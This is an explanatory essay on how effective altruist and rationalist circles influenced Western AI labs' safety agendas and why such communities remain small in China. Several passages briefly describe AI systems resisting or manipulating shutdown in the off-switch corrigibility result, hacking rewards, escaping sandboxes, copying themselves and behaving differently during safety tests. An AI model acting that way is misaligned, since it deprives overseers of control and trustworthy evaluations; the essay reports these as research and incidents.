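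The careers of Amodei and Paul Christiano followed a similar path at a more senior level. Both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while they worked at OpenAI, and each led OpenAI's safety team at some point. Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary employees came in this way. We can't tell from a list of programmes whether they supplied a tenth of a lab's safety staff or most of it.

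Labs also selected such people themselves. Legg told TIME that he would bring up AGI and its dangers when interviewing job applicants to see how they reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, left her interview worried about her children's future. By 2023, an internal group that Legg had started for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, around a quarter of the company. A founder with strong views, including a Chinese one, could select staff this way without help from effective altruists.

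### Vocabulary and documents

Many of the words that labs use for the problem came from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. Campos and Schiff give "alignment" and "corrigibility" as examples. An aligned AI system behaves according to the values of some person or group, and a corrigible one lets people correct it or switch it off.

Corrigibility is hard to specify. Burden et al. describe a result by Nate Soares and colleagues, who considered an AI that maximises a score and has an off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI expects 10 points for finishing its task. If a shutdown is worth 2 points, the AI does better by stopping people from reaching the switch, and if it is worth 15, the AI does better by alarming them into pressing it. Setting both at 10 gives the AI a reason to try something reckless, because it scores more than 10 if the gamble succeeds and can force a shutdown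 to collect 10 if it fails. This result gave researchers a precise problem to work on, whereas earlier writers had mostly offered warnings.

The ideas still had to reach people who trained real systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives much of the credit to a 2016 paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose authors included Amodei and Christiano. The paper replaced talk of superintelligence with five problems that an engineer could study:

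- An AI may cause damage on the way to its goal.
- It may hack its reward.
- People may be unable to check its work often enough.
- It may do something dangerous while exploring.
- It may fail when conditions differ from those of its training.

None of these requires a belief in superintelligence, which probably helped them spread. Reward hacking is now a standard concern in Chinese technical papers too, though researchers can use the term without having heard of LessWrong.

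The communities also shaped how labs make safety promises. Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, which incubated the testing group now called METR. When Anthropic published its "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, it thanked that group for its help. This early frontier safety policy tied the safeguards Anthropic must have to the dangerous abilities its models show. OpenAI and DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

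This route leaves the best evidence of the four, because we can compare documents but not people's motives. It's also the easiest to copy. One of the Chinese teams Colville met had drawn on METR's work for its own safety framework, apparently without needing personal ties to effective altruists.

### What scholars make of the field

Ahmed and her colleagues looked for the shared habits that hold AI safety researchers together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, a study of how a community behaves. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. According to the abstract on the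 Princeton CITP website, the spread of these members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the global debate about AI.

This supports the claim about origins, but the study covered places where the community gathers, so it was bound to find the community there. To show how much the community influences a lab, someone would have to ask people inside the lab why a particular executive gave a particular warning. "Ensures" is also a strong word, since a company can outvote or ignore its safety researchers.

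Campos and Schiff based their history on published sources, and they call for interviews and further historical research. Their account is good evidence of who knew whom, but weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. They attribute the field's rise to ideas, social ties, donors and geography, because rationalist culture became prominent in Silicon Valley, where most of the leading labs started. A founder in Hangzhou would have had to look for an idea that a founder in Silicon Valley might hear about at a party.

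The main criticism of the field is that it's too uniform. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises complaints that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism encouraged people to think alike and shut out everyone else. *Epistemic Norms* adds that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish more of their evidence so that strangers can check it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that distance from universities freed researchers from academic baggage but may also have deprived them of some of academia's strengths.

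Where an idea came from doesn't tell us whether it's true, though a critic could use these shared origins to argue that Western talk of superintelligence is just a clique's obsession, and that Chinese labs are quiet because they escaped it. When three lab leaders who know the same people give the same warning, however, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

The answer also depends on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple account on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts. By that standard, effective altruists didn't invent the field. *Studying People to Study AI* traces part of the field's history to older work on technology ethics and on accidents in complex engineering systems. The case for the communities' influence is much stronger for superintelligence safety.

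Greater worry about technology in Western societies doesn't by itself explain why labs there talk about extinction. Researchers in AI ethics, the West's other big group of AI critics, work on problems such as bias, surveillance and privacy, and Campos and Schiff credit them with unusual success in getting governments' attention. But many of them think talk of extinction is overblown or a distraction, and their community didn't produce the warnings about superintelligence.

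### Who worried first, and who worried separately?

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the alignment problem in *Science* in 1960, about two decades before Eliezer Yudkowsky was born. He warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that we gave it the purpose we really want.

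I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, made the argument for recursive self-improvement in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge built on Good's idea and raised the possibility of human extinction.

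These writers show that people can come to fear superintelligence without either community, and anyone in Beijing can read them. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the communities brought the subject into Western labs. Good's paper had been in print for about 45 years when Hassabis spoke in 2010, and for most of that time serious AI researchers could ignore it without embarrassment. As late as 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other risks to humanity very seriously, placed Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. The two communities gave institutions, money and a path to employment to an old idea that respectable people laughed at.

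They also had good timing. Neural networks began improving rapidly in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book came out. Burden et al. think the book and the new technology together attracted researchers and money. I don't see how to separate their effects with only one history to look at. Perhaps the book would have sold few copies if AI had been stagnant, and perhaps AI researchers would have started to worry without Bostrom once their programs got good enough.

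Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is a partly independent case. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out his argument that the danger lies in a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that its goals may not match human values, which are very hard to specify, and that a sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and acquire resources. Russell used the language of decisions and utility that his field already used, so his colleagues could follow the argument without joining either community. But the steps are so close to Bostrom's that he can hardly have been working in isolation.

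Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are better evidence that the concern arose independently. They had long dismissed Legg's forecast, and Legg says they thought he was "pretty crazy". Both changed their minds in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. Hinton had heard the argument before. Mallaby recounts an earlier conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and said that he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Seeing what the machines could do seems to have made Hinton a public campaigner about losing control of AI, which years of contact with people who worried about it hadn't done.

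Even then, organisations with roots in the older movement arranged the public statements. Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. A few weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and the heads of the leading Western AI companies signed it along with Hinton and Bengio. Although signing took very little effort, someone had to write the statement, know whom to ask, and make it awkward for a chief executive to refuse.

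### Does the origin still explain the talk in 2026?

The influence of effective altruists and rationalists explains less of Western labs' safety work each year. Several labs now have safety teams, budgets and published policies that would remain even if every effective altruist on staff left. In April 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper, with Legg among its authors, on preventing severe harm from AGI. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper contained no specific explanation of how AGI might cause human extinction. A big company's safety paper can differ in style from writing on LessWrong even when its subject came partly from there.

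Recent events also give people reasons for concern that don't come from philosophy. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who followed the news could see that a company had lost control of its own software. Before that, people who warned about loss of control had to rely mostly on arguments and laboratory examples.

In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The concern has spread far beyond the few people whom the field could afford to pay in 2015. I don't know how many of the signatories are effective altruists or rationalists, and we can't tell from the number alone whether they were reacting to the attack, to their daily work or to a book they read as students. They also signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies, just as Liu Shengyu posted for himself and not for DeepSeek. Still, it is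 harder for companies to avoid the subject when more than a thousand of their employees have signed such a letter.

Incidents alone don't seem to be enough to make labs talk about superintelligence safety, though, or Chinese labs would talk about it more than they do. Their agents have also hacked their rewards and tried to get around restrictions, and their engineers have described this in technical papers. One possible reason for the difference is that Western engineers had already heard for years that AI systems would seek resources and resist control. When an agent left its sandbox, they could see it as the start of what they had been told to expect, while an engineer who hadn't heard those predictions might see it as a bug.

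The other possibility is that the Western incidents were worse. No Chinese lab has disclosed an attack by its agents on another company, so we haven't seen how a Chinese lab's leaders would respond to one. Looking at labs whose histories differ from Anthropic's, such as Meta, xAI and Mistral, helps somewhat. The most informative case would be a serious, public loss of control at a Chinese lab whose staff have had little contact with either community.

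## How many people and organisations in China work on existential risk from AI?

Nobody has published a reliable headcount, and the answer depends a lot on whom one counts. At a rough guess, at least several hundred people in China now write research papers on the dangers of advanced AI. Very few people there work only on these dangers, and there is little sign of a social scene like the one that introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

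A movement, a profession and a research field can each be small while the others are large. A movement is made up of people who meet, argue and recruit their friends to a cause, usually unpaid. A profession is made up of jobs that outsiders can apply for and that pay enough to live on. A research field includes everyone who publishes on a problem, whatever their job title. In the West the movement came early and helped fund the other two, whereas in China professors started publishing without much of a movement behind them.

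### Lao Mein's guess

In 2023 the pseudonymous LessWrong user Lao Mein wrote two posts about AI safety in China. The guess that 10 to 20 people had jobs in the field comes from the second, *AI Safety in China*. He also thought that fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment, and he told a critic, "There is no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky." He believed the field's only foothold was a group of foreign effective altruists who spent nearly all their time trying to attract newcomers, without much success.

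Lao Mein had worked at small companies and wanted to join the field himself, so his impression is some evidence. But he didn't list any names or explain how he reached his conclusion. One reader of his first post complained that it had almost no evidence and asked for links. A critic of the second post called it "quite strange" and said nothing supported its sweeping claims about Beijing's ambitions. Another commenter pointed out that several prominent people from China had just signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and asked whether that changed his mind.

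The count probably should have included Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He was one of the signatories, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), and has also warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He is Chinese, but in 2023 he didn't yet lead the Beijing safety institute he now directs, so a count of people with AI safety jobs could easily have missed him.

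About a year after Lao Mein wrote, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which together are very unlikely to have fewer than ten people. The comparison is slightly unfair to him because Concordia counted a wider range of work, including research on making language models forget dangerous knowledge. His figure may have been about right for the people he knew of in 2023, but it doesn't show how large the field is in 2026.

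### Is there a movement?

Nobody seems to have counted effective altruist or rationalist groups in China since then, and a group with China in its name may not be a Chinese group. The China & Global Priorities Group, for example, ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023, and its members' reading grew into the *China x AI Reference List August 2025 Update* (2025). The list is meant for people who want to learn about China, so it is better evidence of interest in China than of a Chinese movement.

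Some Chinese readers are interested in AI safety. A person interviewed on the subject by a Chinese magazine said in a reply to Lao Mein's first post that the interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A few readers then got in touch to ask about AI safety or effective altruism. That is a respectable audience for a niche subject, but people reading an article doesn't put any pressure on a lab.

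The American podcaster Nathan Labenz looked for an informal community concerned with AI risk when he spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he recalls asking a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether people there compared their p(doom), or estimated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also said that people didn't read "AI 2027", an American scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, because it was "too political".

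This comes from one anonymous professor, who may not know what students say in group chats. But it fits Labenz's broader impression that a visitor from the American field looking for counterparts in China will mostly meet academics with ordinary careers. These academics may be just as worried as the people who post on LessWrong, but they don't seem to have built a shared social life around the worry, as people in California did.

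### Who gets paid?

Concordia AI is the clearest example of an organisation in China that works full-time on these risks and is not part of a university or the state. Wendell Wallach interviewed two of its staff for Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and introduced it as an independent Beijing-based organisation focused on AI safety and governance. Labenz had earlier interviewed its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

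Concordia has had some contact with effective altruism. For example, a staff member's talk on AGI safety in China circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum. But its everyday work looks more like a think tank's. By the end of October 2026 it had sent out 31 numbered briefs in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which has the same title as Lao Mein's post. On 14 July it released the 2026 edition of its report on the state of the field, along with a searchable database of papers and research groups. Five days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models.

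The platform plots the capabilities of 47 models against their safety in five areas, including loss of control. Labenz noticed that Concordia publishes all this openly online, in Chinese and English, without apparent trouble. So people can run an independent organisation in Beijing that writes about AI escaping human control, at least if they are careful about how they do it.

Concordia's size is harder to establish. Four people wrote the 2026 report, so Concordia presumably employs at least four. Even with 40 employees, it would be a small organisation in a country of 1.4 billion people.

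There are few others like it. Nick Corvino, who wrote the ChinaTalk essay on safety funding, describes the remaining independent groups as thinly staffed or financially opaque, and counts only a "handful of positions" outside an underfunded PhD track. The rules on charities and foreign money are much of the reason. The larger institutions belong to the state or depend on it, and Corvino points out that none of them exists mainly for safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains its own models. The industry ministry's think tank, which announced the Chinese safety commitments in 2024, has a much broader mission. Corvino considers a national standards committee's working group on AI safety arguably the most consequential safety body in China, but it has few places.

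Someone who searched Chinese job advertisements for "AI safety" would find a good deal more work than this suggests, much of it unrelated to existential risk. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, and regulators also use it for keeping politically unacceptable material out of a chatbot's answers. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what a company must prepare before it can launch a public chatbot:

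- a safety assessment of more than 100 pages
- a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms
- a set of test questions, which can run to tens of thousands, to check that the model answers or refuses correctly

More than 6,000 products and algorithms had gone through the process by March 2026, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer to help with the paperwork. People whose job is to check whether a chatbot will discuss Taiwan aren't working on the risk of human extinction, though a few of the larger safety firms may move on to testing for more dangerous capabilities as AI agents spread.

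The biggest gap in any count is safety staff at the labs. Concordia's newsletter mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, and at least one of the teams Colville met had its own safety framework. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people there work on safety. If the number is large, China has a more developed AI safety profession than Corvino's essay suggests, but its members need their employers' permission to speak publicly.

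### The research field

The claim that China lacks people who work on existential risk from AI is weakest when it comes to research. For several years, Concordia has been counting Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most capable models). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures from Concordia's latest report.

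| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15, on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 are at universities |

By these figures, output nearly quadrupled in about two years. The early part of the trend is less certain. Labenz, using Concordia's database, describes a couple of papers a month in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with an average of nearly 15 a month over a period that began late that year. Either output jumped within a few months, or Concordia changed what it counts. The two later figures also cover single months, so a conference deadline could distort them.

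The number of papers allows a rough estimate of the number of people. If April 2026 was typical, Chinese researchers produce almost 700 of these papers a year. If each paper has six authors and each author appears on four papers, about 1,000 people write them, though both of those numbers are invented. With three authors per paper and six papers per author, the total falls to about 340. Either figure is far above 20. Most of these people would be students and professors who also do other work. EconoTimes also cautions that counts of papers don't measure funding or full-time jobs.

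Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. China's output would equal the low figure and be perhaps a fifth of the high one. The range is too wide to show who is ahead, but even at the high end, China has its own field of such research.

It's less clear how much of this research concerns existential risk. Some of it plainly does, such as a paper Chinese researchers published in December 2024 on AI systems that can copy themselves, which would make them much harder to shut down. Another paper, from May 2025, is about models that behave differently during safety tests. Concordia's 2024 report also mentions tests for "power-seeking". But its database includes work on images that trick robots into doing the wrong thing, which could cause factory accidents even if nobody builds superintelligence. Concordia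 decides which papers to include, and as an organisation that promotes AI safety in China, it has some interest in the field looking active.

The universities are starting to build places for such researchers to meet. While Labenz was in China, Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in Beijing. Speakers at the launch said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where AI safety researchers share offices and see each other regularly. They counted about 16 such hubs in the world, and planned to send students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing. A European professor on the founding board is moving there. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the launch, so foreigners may underestimate the size of the Chinese field.

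### From a few scientists to a national network

Chinese concern about advanced AI goes back about as far as Altman's blog post. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about the prospect of much more powerful AI in 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest conducted dozens of interviews, read hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, and found that such concerns were circulating among technical experts by the late 2010s. The idea appeared in a government document in 2021, when a committee advising the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

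A handful of people then did most of the work of creating an institution to address this concern. Singer and colleagues call them policy entrepreneurs, people who use their connections to promote an idea to government when they see an opportunity.

| Person | Position | Work on severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award | Helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety |
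| Xue Lan | Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua | Led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western experts together to discuss the worst risks and agree on public statements about them. By mid-2025 they had produced three statements warning of existential risks from loss of human control over AI or malicious use of it. Xue signed two of them. The Dialogues show that some of China's most eminent scientists are willing to sign such a warning, but as a series of meetings they add almost nothing to a count of people in China who work on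 the problem.

Yao has said much the same thing in China. At the government-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared building AI to creating a new species far more powerful than ourselves and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." That is at least as blunt as Altman's warning in 2015.

In November 2023 Britain invited China to a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies whose work includes testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July the Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system among its goals for the next five years, though it didn't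 specify which risks it meant.

Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then rushed to set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's national institute. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Chinese AI safety organisations would have been hard to count that autumn because it was difficult to tell which of them existed beyond a web page.

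The winner was a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name is the one on Zeng's slide, and "network" describes it better than "association". Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the industry ministry's think tank and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member is a ministry body that mostly supports industrial development, perhaps included to balance the members that focus more on safety. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

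CnAISDA added very little new capacity. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had already described most of its members before the association existed. According to Corvino, it has no budget or staff of its own, so counting it as a new organisation would mean counting the same professors twice. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a platform for talking to foreigners, without the means to do much research or testing itself. Some of its members do test models, for anything from whether a model embarrasses China to whether it can help someone make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders can't always judge how good the tests are.

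CnAISDA's focus is more unusual than its structure. When France and India announced their own versions in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. CnAISDA's leading figures often discuss that possibility. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that in July 2025 the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

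A year later, CnAISDA's authority within China was still uncertain. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* listed it as an "emerging" technical network alongside ministries, regulators and the army, and concluded that Beijing still had no body with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mainly to get a seat in international discussions. If they're right, the scientists got their institution by offering the state something it wanted for other reasons, but this gave them no power over the labs.

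China's research on existential risk from AI in 2026 is probably ahead of the West's in 2015. But the Western groups of that time had friends who ran AI labs or would soon run them, whereas the best-connected people in the Chinese network mostly have influence with officials.

Yao is the main exception. He runs an undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, known as the Yao Class, whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. A founder or engineer who studied there could have heard Yao make the case for worrying about extinction without meeting an effective altruist.

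## Why did these communities stay small in China?

Since 2017, Chinese law has made it very hard for foreigners to build a movement in China or to pay Chinese people to build one. This is probably the biggest reason the communities are still small, but it doesn't explain why they were already missing before 2017, or why no rich Chinese donor has stepped in since. Two other factors may help explain this. Western effective altruists chose to hold back, and Chinese people may distrust organised altruism.

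Nick Corvino argues in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that law and money kept these communities small. When he lived in Beijing, he met plenty of talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. He thinks the field lacked jobs rather than interested people, and he attributes the shortage partly to two laws passed in 2016.

### The two laws

The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), first passed in March 2016, requires a new charity to register with the civil affairs department, report on its work and finances every year, and get a separate certificate before it asks the general public for money. A group without the certificate can raise money through a charity that has one, but that charity then controls the money.

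These rules are a nuisance, but they don't forbid a charity for AI safety. The law's list of charitable activities includes developing science, preventing "public hazards", and other work in the public interest. A charity can also approach specific donors, such as its own sponsors and council members, from the day it registers, so one rich backer could legally fund a research group. The law requires officials to register any group that meets the requirements, but officials decide whether a group meets them. The law also bans charities from endangering national security or the public interest, and officials could interpret that ban very broadly.

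In December 2023, the legislature amended the Charity Law to put charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino quotes this clause as if it had been in the law from the start, but it doesn't appear in China Development Brief's *CDB's Translation of The Charity Law of the People's Republic of China*, which gives the law as first passed. The same amendment required charities to report each year on their cooperation with overseas groups, but it also cut the wait for a fundraising certificate from two years to one. So the clause can't explain why AI safety charities failed to appear between 2016 and 2023, though the Party could influence charities without it.

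The Overseas NGO Law is much stricter. Suppose that a London charity wants to pay two graduates in Beijing to run a reading group on AI risk. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016), which took effect on 1 January 2017, it has two options:

1. It can open a representative office. A Chinese organisation from an official directory has to agree to supervise it, and then the public security authorities (the police) have to register it. The supervisor must approve its plans and spending every year.
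2. It can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner, such as a public institution. The partner gets any official approval it needs, files the paperwork 15 days in advance and handles the money through its own bank account. The activity can last up to a year, after which the partner has to file again.

If the charity just sends the graduates money, it breaks the law, and so do graduates who knowingly accept it. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016), a guide written before the law took effect, warned that the law could cover any funding of, or collaboration with, a Chinese institution or individual. A graduate who could work at Alibaba instead would need to care a lot about AI risk to take that chance.

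Even a law-abiding foreign charity can't raise money in mainland China, pay for political activities or, generally, recruit members. The ban on recruiting probably hurts a movement most. A research project doesn't need members, but effective altruism spreads mainly when people bring in their friends. The law doesn't stop Chinese students from starting a reading group on their own, but they would have to do it without foreign money.

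Corvino summarises this law accurately, and if anything he understates how strict it is. He also mentions Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90 per cent of their funding from abroad but, in the years after the law, came to get the same share from within China. That is good evidence that the law changed behaviour. It also shows that many non-profits replaced foreign donors with Chinese ones, which AI safety groups mostly haven't managed to do.

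If China's Foreign NGO Law kept effective altruism out, that was probably an accident, and it did not require officials in Beijing to have an opinion about superintelligence. NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law* lists the Ministry of Public Security as the law's main drafter, and ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* reports that the government saw foreign NGOs as a security issue first and a civil society issue second. Corvino gives human rights groups as an example of the organisations whose influence Beijing wanted to limit.

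Foreign universities and scientific institutes have an easier time, because the law leaves their exchanges with Chinese counterparts to separate regulations. This may partly explain why Chinese work on AI risk takes place mostly in universities. A professor at Berkeley can work with a professor at Tsinghua under academic rules, but a Berkeley charity that wants to pay for a meetup in the same district has to deal with the police.

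### How much money is missing?

The table uses Corvino's figures for donations in 2023 and for billionaires. The dollar amounts for individuals follow from his percentages.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% (about $4.6 billion) | 67% (about $373 billion) |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Billionaires | 539, worth $2.2 trillion | 989, worth $8.4 trillion |

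Americans give about 27 times as much as Chinese donors overall, and about 80 times as much if we count only individuals. Individual donors matter here because they are usually the first to fund strange causes. Thiel could support Yudkowsky's institute because he found it interesting. A company's managers would have to explain such a gift to their colleagues and perhaps to officials, and a donation to build a school is much easier to explain.

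The small total of Chinese giving doesn't fully explain the shortage, though. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. Even if all of that came from Americans, it would be about 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be $9 million to $23 million a year. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes each spent about $1 million in 2015, so Chinese giving is already large enough to pay for a larger field than the one that influenced OpenAI's founders.

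Chinese donors also gave about a tenth of their 2023 donations, or roughly $2 billion, to scientific research, several times what Western philanthropists spend on AI safety. But Corvino finds that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money. He attributes this to donors' preference for established causes that the state already approves of. Health and education together received 62 per cent of donations, and 70 per cent of the largest philanthropists gave to education.

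The lack of a community could also explain the lack of money. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried took existential risk from AI seriously before they invested in Anthropic. If Chinese billionaires rarely meet anyone who takes superintelligence seriously, they won't fund the people who might persuade other billionaires.

The dates also fit poorly with the legal explanation. Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom's institute and LessWrong were all running before 2016, but nothing comparable had started in China by then. The state already had rules for donors and foundations, including the National People's Congress' *Public Welfare Donations Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999), which counted science as a good cause, and the State Council's *Regulations on the Management of Foundations*, which date from 2005 or earlier. But Shieh's figures show that foreign money could still enter China. In 2012, a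 Western donor could probably have funded a small group in Beijing without much trouble.

In 2012, however, the Western groups had very little money to send. They found a wealthy funder just as China made foreign funding difficult. Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, less than three months after the Overseas NGO Law took effect.

### Did effective altruists hold themselves back?

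To some extent they did. In March 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers service 80,000 Hours, advised effective altruists to delay most translations of their material, and to wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. He knew more about China than most of them did. He had lived there for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese. His post, *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), gives four reasons:

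- First impressions are hard to undo. Many people in Britain and America still thought that 80,000 Hours mainly told people to earn a lot and give it away, however often its staff denied it.
- The ideas are hard to translate.
- The English material was out of date. The best-known introduction, *Doing Good Better*, was mostly about global health, while the movement's leaders had become more interested in emerging technologies and the long-term future.
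- Mass outreach oversimplifies complicated ideas, and a few committed people achieve more than thousands who have vaguely heard of them.

Todd's post describes several problems with presenting these ideas in Chinese. The first Chinese name for effective altruism used a word for altruism that implies a great deal of self-sacrifice. The name also sounded foreign and somewhat like a political ideology, which the government might not like. One possible translation of "existential risk" differed by only one character from the title of a computer game. Todd suggested quoting Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who argued for universal concern around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

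He wanted the movement to start in China with personal conversations, build a group of about 100 people who understood both the ideas and the country, and only then publish carefully tested material. In an article from around the same time, Todd and Brian Tse urged effective altruists to become China specialists who could help Western and Chinese organisations work together. Tse later founded Concordia AI, so this cautious approach may have helped to produce the best-known independent AI safety organisation in China. But training specialists will produce fewer members than recruiting the public.

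Replying to the post, David Moss pointed out that most of the arguments were against publicity, not translation, and that leaders of small groups wanted something to discuss in their own language. An organiser from the Czech Republic, where effective altruists had gone ahead and built a group, worried that volunteers would lose their motivation if they had to wait, but even he thought China was extremely difficult and not a typical case. An organiser with experience in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd, because German newspapers kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide.

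A Chinese national living in the West replied to Todd's post, broadly agreeing with him but doubting that personal outreach was safe. About ten years earlier, the commenter's missionary friends had reported that the police closely monitored their activities, sometimes harassed them and kept meetings under 20 people. The commenter didn't know whether this was still true or would apply to effective altruists. If it did, Todd's group of 100 might attract more police attention than a translated book would.

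In January 2022, Todd thought the post had had some influence, since people still asked him about it. By then he was more in favour of expansion. He wished he had put more emphasis on building a capable team of native speakers and then investing heavily in it, and he praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example.

The movement's later spending suggests China was a special case. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to translate material on effective altruism, existential risk and rationality. The recipients worked in Japanese, Russian and Arabic, which Todd had wanted to delay as much as Chinese, and in Persian, Hindi and Serbian. Chinese isn't on the list, and a later version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*, adds Vietnamese but not Chinese. In August 2022, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*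 asked whether there was any Mandarin equivalent of a popular introductory course on AGI safety.

The translation grants covered Russian and Arabic but not Chinese, so the reason seems to be specific to China rather than general caution about translation. The Overseas NGO Law is an obvious possible reason, since a grant to a translator in Shanghai could have put the translator at risk. But the foundation gives no reason, and it may have had no good applicants for Chinese or paid for Chinese translations under another heading.

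Much of Todd's caution was a response to Chinese politics. He thought a bad first impression would be especially hard to correct in China because the government might censor the movement, and he noted that foreign non-profits couldn't raise money there. Even if an effective altruist in Oxford freely decides not to publish in Chinese for fear of the censors, censorship is still a large part of the explanation.

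### Do Chinese people distrust organised altruism?

Lao Mein claimed in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) that a view he considered very common in China left any altruistic approach to AI alignment "doomed to fail". The Charities Aid Foundation's survey of charitable behaviour gives his claim some support. China came 144th out of 145 countries, according to South China Morning Post's *September start date set for China's first charity law*. Corvino also heard doubts about donating when he interviewed people off the record.

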